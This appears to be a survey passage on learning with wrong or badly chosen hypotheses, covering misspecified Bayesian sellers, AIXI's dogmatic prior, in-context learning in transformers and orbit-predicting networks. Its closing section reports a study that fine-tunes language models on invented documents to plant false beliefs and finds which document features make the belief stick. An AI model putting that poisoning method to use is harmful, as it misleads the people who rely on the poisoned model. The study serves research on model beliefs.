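The two-curve seller could discover the problem with a predictive check like the one for the coin. After 100 days at a price of 6, average sales would be within about 0.2 of 3, while the nearer curve predicts 2. But Fudenberg and colleagues point out that both curves give every finite sales record a positive probability, so even endless cycling does not strictly contradict the seller's beliefs. They suggest reading the cycles as a prediction of what happens until a seller who is not purely Bayesian tests the model and rejects it.

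Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Lanzani that an agent can go through repeated cycles of behaviour even when it knows its model may be wrong.

*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) keeps the wrong models but changes the updating rule, so that the learner reacts less and less to new observations. One such rule moves the weights only 1/n of the way to the Bayesian posterior at observation n. The weights for the last section's coin, which has a bias of 0.6, then settle on the mixture that forecasts it correctly. The rule would not help the seller in the same way, because every average of 12 − p and 8 − p has the wrong slope.

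A wrong model might also disappear because the people who hold it do badly. *Which misspecifications persist* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies this over generations of agents who each estimate their model from data. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) considers groups whose members keep one model for life and interact with each other. A seller stuck at a price of 5 earns 25 a day and could lose ground to rivals who earn 28. The worker whose results exactly match expectations would have to notice that others were doing better.

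### Bad priors over a class that contains the truth

The seller may keep charging 5 even if the true demand curve is added to the class. At that price, 10 − p and the true curve, 15 − 2p, both predict sales of 5, so the data cannot distinguish them. A seller who is nearly sure of 10 − p expects to gain little by trying another price.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that a seller's misperception can persist even if the seller values information and plans ahead optimally. The seller learns a linear relationship with normal noise, and the true relationship is among those the seller considers possible. If the prior is concentrated closely enough around certain wrong equilibria, the seller remains there with a probability as close to one as desired. This holds however patient the seller is, as long as future profit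 counts for less than present profit.

A much larger class of hypotheses does not solve the problem either. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends the Solomonoff mixture from prediction to action. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI never explores under some priors, even though they give every computable environment a positive weight.

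Their construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy, such as always pressing the left one of two buttons. They then define an environment ν, which behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy and pays zero forever after the first departure from it. They call this outcome hell. The new mixture, which they call the dogmatic prior, is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

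With ε = 0.01, ν has about 99 percent of the weight. While the agent presses the left button, ν and ξ make the same forecasts, so no observation changes their relative weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent values pressing the right button at no more than about 0.0099. It therefore keeps pressing left as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every time.

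The same prior barely harms prediction. Because ξ′ dominates ξ, a forecaster that used ξ′ to predict what happens when someone else presses the buttons would have a total log loss at most log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits, higher than one that used ξ. The agent's forecasts of its own observations are just as good. It is wrong about the button it never presses, and this error adds nothing to its log loss but may deprive it of almost all the available reward. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that the choice of universal machine, which changes a Solomonoff predictor's total loss by at most a constant, can completely change what AIXI does.

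Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The first m bits of each program determine which of the agent's actions the universal machine reverses. Averaged over all programs, the forecasts do not depend on the actions, so every policy looks equally good. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because none of its programs is shorter than m bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

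*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions an earlier conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Results like these refute it. Thompson sampling can help here too, because the agent sometimes acts on a hypothesis in which the right button is safe. Choosing by the worst case would not make an agent more willing to press the button, since hell is the worst case. But if the button really does lead to hell, an agent that explores every action will end up there.

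## Neural networks given tasks unlike their training data

Nobody writes down a neural network's hypotheses in advance, as someone did for the seller, the regression analyst and AIXI. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the network's loss on a large set of examples. The parameters usually stay fixed after training, but many networks can still pick up a pattern from examples in their input. For instance, a language model given three English words with their French translations can translate a fourth. This ability, called in-context learning, resembles Bayesian updating, with the trained network supplying the prior and the examples serving as data.

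### How training produces a prior

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, explain where the resemblance comes from. Suppose that each training item comes from drawing a task at random and then drawing some examples of it. The network sees all but the last outcome and forecasts that one. Its average log loss is then

(a part the network cannot change) + average of D( p(y | examples) ‖ q(y | examples) )

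where q is the network's forecast and p is the forecast of a Bayesian learner whose prior is the distribution of training tasks. Reducing the loss therefore moves the network towards this Bayesian learner. The two match exactly if the training data are unlimited, the network can represent the Bayesian forecast, and training finds the best parameters.

The training loss doesn't measure how a network behaves on inputs that never occur in training. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks to output 0 when the input was 0 and 1 when it was 1. All of them learned this, but their outputs differed for inputs between 0 and 1. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made the outputs in that range much more predictable.

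A network's architecture, or how its parts are connected, can also make some forecasts impossible. Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different parts of the input by taking weighted averages. Müller and colleagues took a transformer that does not use the order of its examples and trained it on coins with biases from 0.01 to 0.99. For a Bayesian learner with this prior, the probability of another head rises from 0.66 after one head to 0.91 after ten in a row. The network's forecast stayed the same, and further training could not have corrected it, because an average of ten identical examples equals an average of one.

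A network can therefore fail on a new task for several reasons. The input may contain too few examples, or the network may give the right pattern a prior that is low but not zero. More examples will help in both cases. If the pattern is outside the class, the error can remain however many examples the input contains, and removing it may require different training or a different architecture.

### Functions outside the training family

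Müller and colleagues also trained transformers on known families of functions, using up to 100 noisy points at a time. They could calculate the exact Bayesian forecast for each family and compare it with the network's.

One network was trained only on step functions, which jump from one height to another. When the points left the position of the jump uncertain, it forecast a smooth slope, which is the average of many possible steps. Another network was trained on waves of a single frequency. Given points from a wave of a different frequency, it forecast a nearly flat line, because waves with many different starting positions fitted about equally well and cancelled out. A third was trained on level waves and straight lines, and could forecast a slightly tilted wave, which belonged to neither group. In all three cases the exact Bayesian forecast was similar to the network's.

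The exact Bayesian forecast for the tilted wave got worse with more points because the posterior concentrated on a single wrong hypothesis, as it did for the coin with a bias between two candidates. The network's forecast remained a tilted wave. Müller and colleagues count this difference from the exact forecast as an error in the network's approximation, although it kept the network's forecast closer to the right shape.

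The worsening did occur in a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for fitting curves. Müller and colleagues gave it between 10 and 400 points from a step function. With more points, it became more confident in a curve that was too smooth.

The network did share a different Bayesian failure. It was trained on functions with a single step up or a single step down, and tested on points that rose and then fell. An equal mixture of one step up and one step down would have fitted these points well, but each step alone fits some of them very badly, so the posterior gives both little weight. The Bayesian forecast and the network's were both much too flat. When Müller and colleagues made the rise and fall larger, the data became even less likely under the training distribution, and the network stopped following the Bayesian forecast. It instead predicted values close to those of the nearest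 points.

### Enough variety in the training tasks

A network can also learn tasks that have zero probability under a prior over its training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers only on a fixed list of linear rules, each with eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. Each sequence contained up to 16 inputs with noisy outcomes, and the network predicted each outcome from the examples before it. The standard training run used 128 million sequences.

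They compared the network with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor divides its prior equally among the listed rules and gives every other rule zero. It has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. The generalising predictor has a normal prior over all possible rules and estimates the coefficients by ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, y holds the outcomes, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero.

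With up to about 64 rules in the list, the network behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new rules. With 32,768 rules, it matched ridge regression even on new rules, where the memorising predictor still did significantly worse. More training on the same list moved the network towards the memorising predictor if the list was shorter than a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. If the list was longer, more training moved the network towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

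Raventós and colleagues considered whether the network had not trained for long enough. They gave a smaller network four times as much training, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. They also considered whether the network had stored the listed rules only roughly. To test this, they replaced each rule in the memorising predictor's prior with a cloud of similar rules and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, but the network still did better than this predictor.

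The threshold was also low compared with the number of possible rules, which grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. It roughly doubled when the number of coefficients doubled, reaching about 65,000 rules for 32 coefficients. But all the new rules were linear and came from the same distribution as the training rules. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn new rules similar to those it was trained on, but does not test whether it could learn another kind of rule.

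### Whether the network later memorises its tasks

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same behaviour with a Bayesian model of training itself. Its hypotheses are the two predictors, and it gives the simpler one a higher prior. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

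ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. Fitting the model to the network's outputs gives γ, α and a third number that adjusts ΔK. The generalising predictor dominates early in training because it is simpler. The memorising predictor takes over when its accumulated advantage exceeds the penalty. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would mean the memorising predictor needed four times as much training to take over.

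Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on linear regression, on a classification task, and on guessing the contents of an urn from balls drawn from it. With only the three fitted numbers for each setting, it predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression (1 is a perfect fit). These tests used sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave extending the model to new tasks for later work.

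They disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when the training tasks are very varied. In their experiments, such networks still drifted slowly towards memorising, although under the model the time required can become infinite. They also reject the claim that the generalising network is non-Bayesian, because they think it can be Bayesian once its preference for simple predictors is taken into account.

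Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, find two thresholds instead of one. They trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each task was a table of these probabilities. With few tables, the network learned to recognise which table had produced a sequence, and failed on sequences from new tables. When the number of tables was above the first threshold, the network first learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checking what had followed them. This method works for any table.

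Between the two thresholds, a network trained for long enough memorised the tables and could no longer handle new ones. The training time before this happened grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of tables and K₂ is the second threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ made it about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues propose that above K₂ the network generalises indefinitely, because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many tables.

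If they are right, limited capacity protects the network's ability to learn new tasks. This fits with earlier findings by Wurgaft and colleagues that wider networks memorised more, and by Raventós and colleagues that making a small network larger raised its threshold. Between Gibson and colleagues' two thresholds, training longer on the same tasks narrows the range of patterns a network can learn from its input.

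### Language models and the Solomonoff mixture

Language models train on far more varied data than these small networks. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that their training approximates the Solomonoff prior and that their forecasts approximate Solomonoff's. The argument has four steps:

1. The model's total log loss on a string is also the approximate length of a code for that string.
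2. A program can use the model to decode the string, then continue it with the help of a random seed. The program consists of the code, the seed and the number of decoding steps.
3. If every such program of length ℓ contributes 2^(−ℓ), the total for a string is at most its probability under the Solomonoff mixture. A lower training loss shortens the codes and raises the total.
4. Forecasts calculated from these totals are, after rescaling, approximately the model's own.

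The third step shows that the total rises towards the Solomonoff probability as the loss falls, but not that it ever gets close. Each program must also contain the model. A model with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each would add 1.6 billion bits to each program, which would make every program's contribution to the total negligible. Wan and Mei avoid this by building the trained model into the universal machine, so its parameters don't count towards the program's length.

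That step is open to Sterkenburg's objection that any computable forecaster approximates Solomonoff's mixture if one can choose the machine that defines the mixture to suit the forecaster. This includes Laplace's rule, which never learns that a sequence alternates between 0 and 1.

Wan and Mei explain in-context learning by the convergence theorem for Solomonoff's forecasts, but by Putnam's argument no computable forecaster can share that guarantee. They also tested filling a prompt with examples on which the model had been less confident of the right answer. This improved classification of text messages, emotions and news, especially for smaller models. The result supports this method of choosing examples, but many other kinds of learner would also gain more from examples they predict poorly.

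Sterkenburg has a related doubt about claims that networks share Solomonoff's preference for simplicity. In a 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues gave networks random parameters and recorded which functions of yes-or-no inputs they computed. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression method, appeared far more often than complicated ones. In this sense, a network's architecture provides a prior over functions before training.

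Sterkenburg calls the finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use in treating this prior as a substitute for Solomonoff's. Every forecaster gives higher probability to strings with short codes under some coding scheme, so every forecaster favors simplicity by some measure. Sterkenburg thinks researchers should instead ask what kinds of data suit a network's particular biases. This objection does not undermine Wurgaft and colleagues' model, which also measures complexity with compression programs, because the model's success depends on how well it predicts the networks, whether or not the measure is universal.

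### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

A network can predict its training data almost perfectly and still fail on a closely related task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens (the units a model's data is split into). It learned to predict the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999.

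Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a smaller set of data, to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law of gravitation, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They next fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies, and found a different formula each time.

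| Source of the force values | Best formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these four formulas for the network do not include the distance. When a simple method that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities learned from the same force data, the search recovered Newton's law for all five galaxies, so a shortage of force data was not the cause. The network had apparently not organised what it learned about orbits in terms of those quantities.

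A network can learn to predict orbits without learning the force that causes them. Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the board game Othello nearly always chose legal moves, but when they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

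They also ran a small test on three 2025 language models (o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not say that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. These models had trained on text about physics, so Newton's law was presumably among their hypotheses. Their failure is better evidence that they gave the law too little weight, or could not apply it, than that their hypothesis class left it out.

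Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had not learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. The network therefore began training with no information about which intervals were next to each other, and it never learned this accurately. Liu and colleagues gave their networks numerical coordinates instead. They also added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up when a network extended an orbit step by step.

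Their networks now predicted orbits well, but by fitting ellipses. To get a network to represent forces, they also had to limit how many past positions it could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² · (acceleration)

A network given only the last two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, but it can use this formula if it computes the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues tested how accurately they could read forces and the ellipse's parameters from the network's internal activity. The table gives approximate R² values.

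| Positions the network can see | Forces | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A transformer can thus learn Newton's law, so the original network's failure did not reflect a fixed limit of the architecture. But the networks with a longer context predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by their accuracy on orbits would therefore favor the one that represents forces less precisely. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would do better on orbits unlike its training data. They also used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did, with a single time step.

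### Training a model on false claims

Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, and with them the prior it brings to its next input. Fine-tuning can therefore give weight to a hypothesis that no prompt could have made the network accept. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned language models on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, then tested how deeply the models believed it. Some of the claims contradict basic physics.

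To find out which features of the documents matter, the experimenters started with documents that mentioned the claim only vaguely, contradicted the imagined world in which it was true, and contained obvious signs of being artificial, such as unfilled placeholders for names. They then had a language model improve one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the imagined world, or having them state the claim more directly, strengthened the belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

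The models also learned the claim about equally well whether the experimenters attributed the documents to well-known people and institutions, attributed them to believable invented ones, or removed all signs of authority. A Bayesian reader who considered the reliability of sources would have treated these versions differently. But fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the text of the documents, which it can do by learning the claim without taking the source into account.

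It is hard to infer a model's prior before fine-tuning from what it believes afterward. A model that comes to accept a false claim may have given it a low probability before, or a probability of zero, which no prompt could have raised. If the model keeps rejecting a claim that contradicts physics, its prior for that claim was not necessarily zero, since its original training included a great deal of text that agrees with real physics. An experimenter could try to separate these cases by first adding more and more evidence for the claim to the prompt, with the parameters fixed, and then fine-tuning the model on documents that contain the same evidence.
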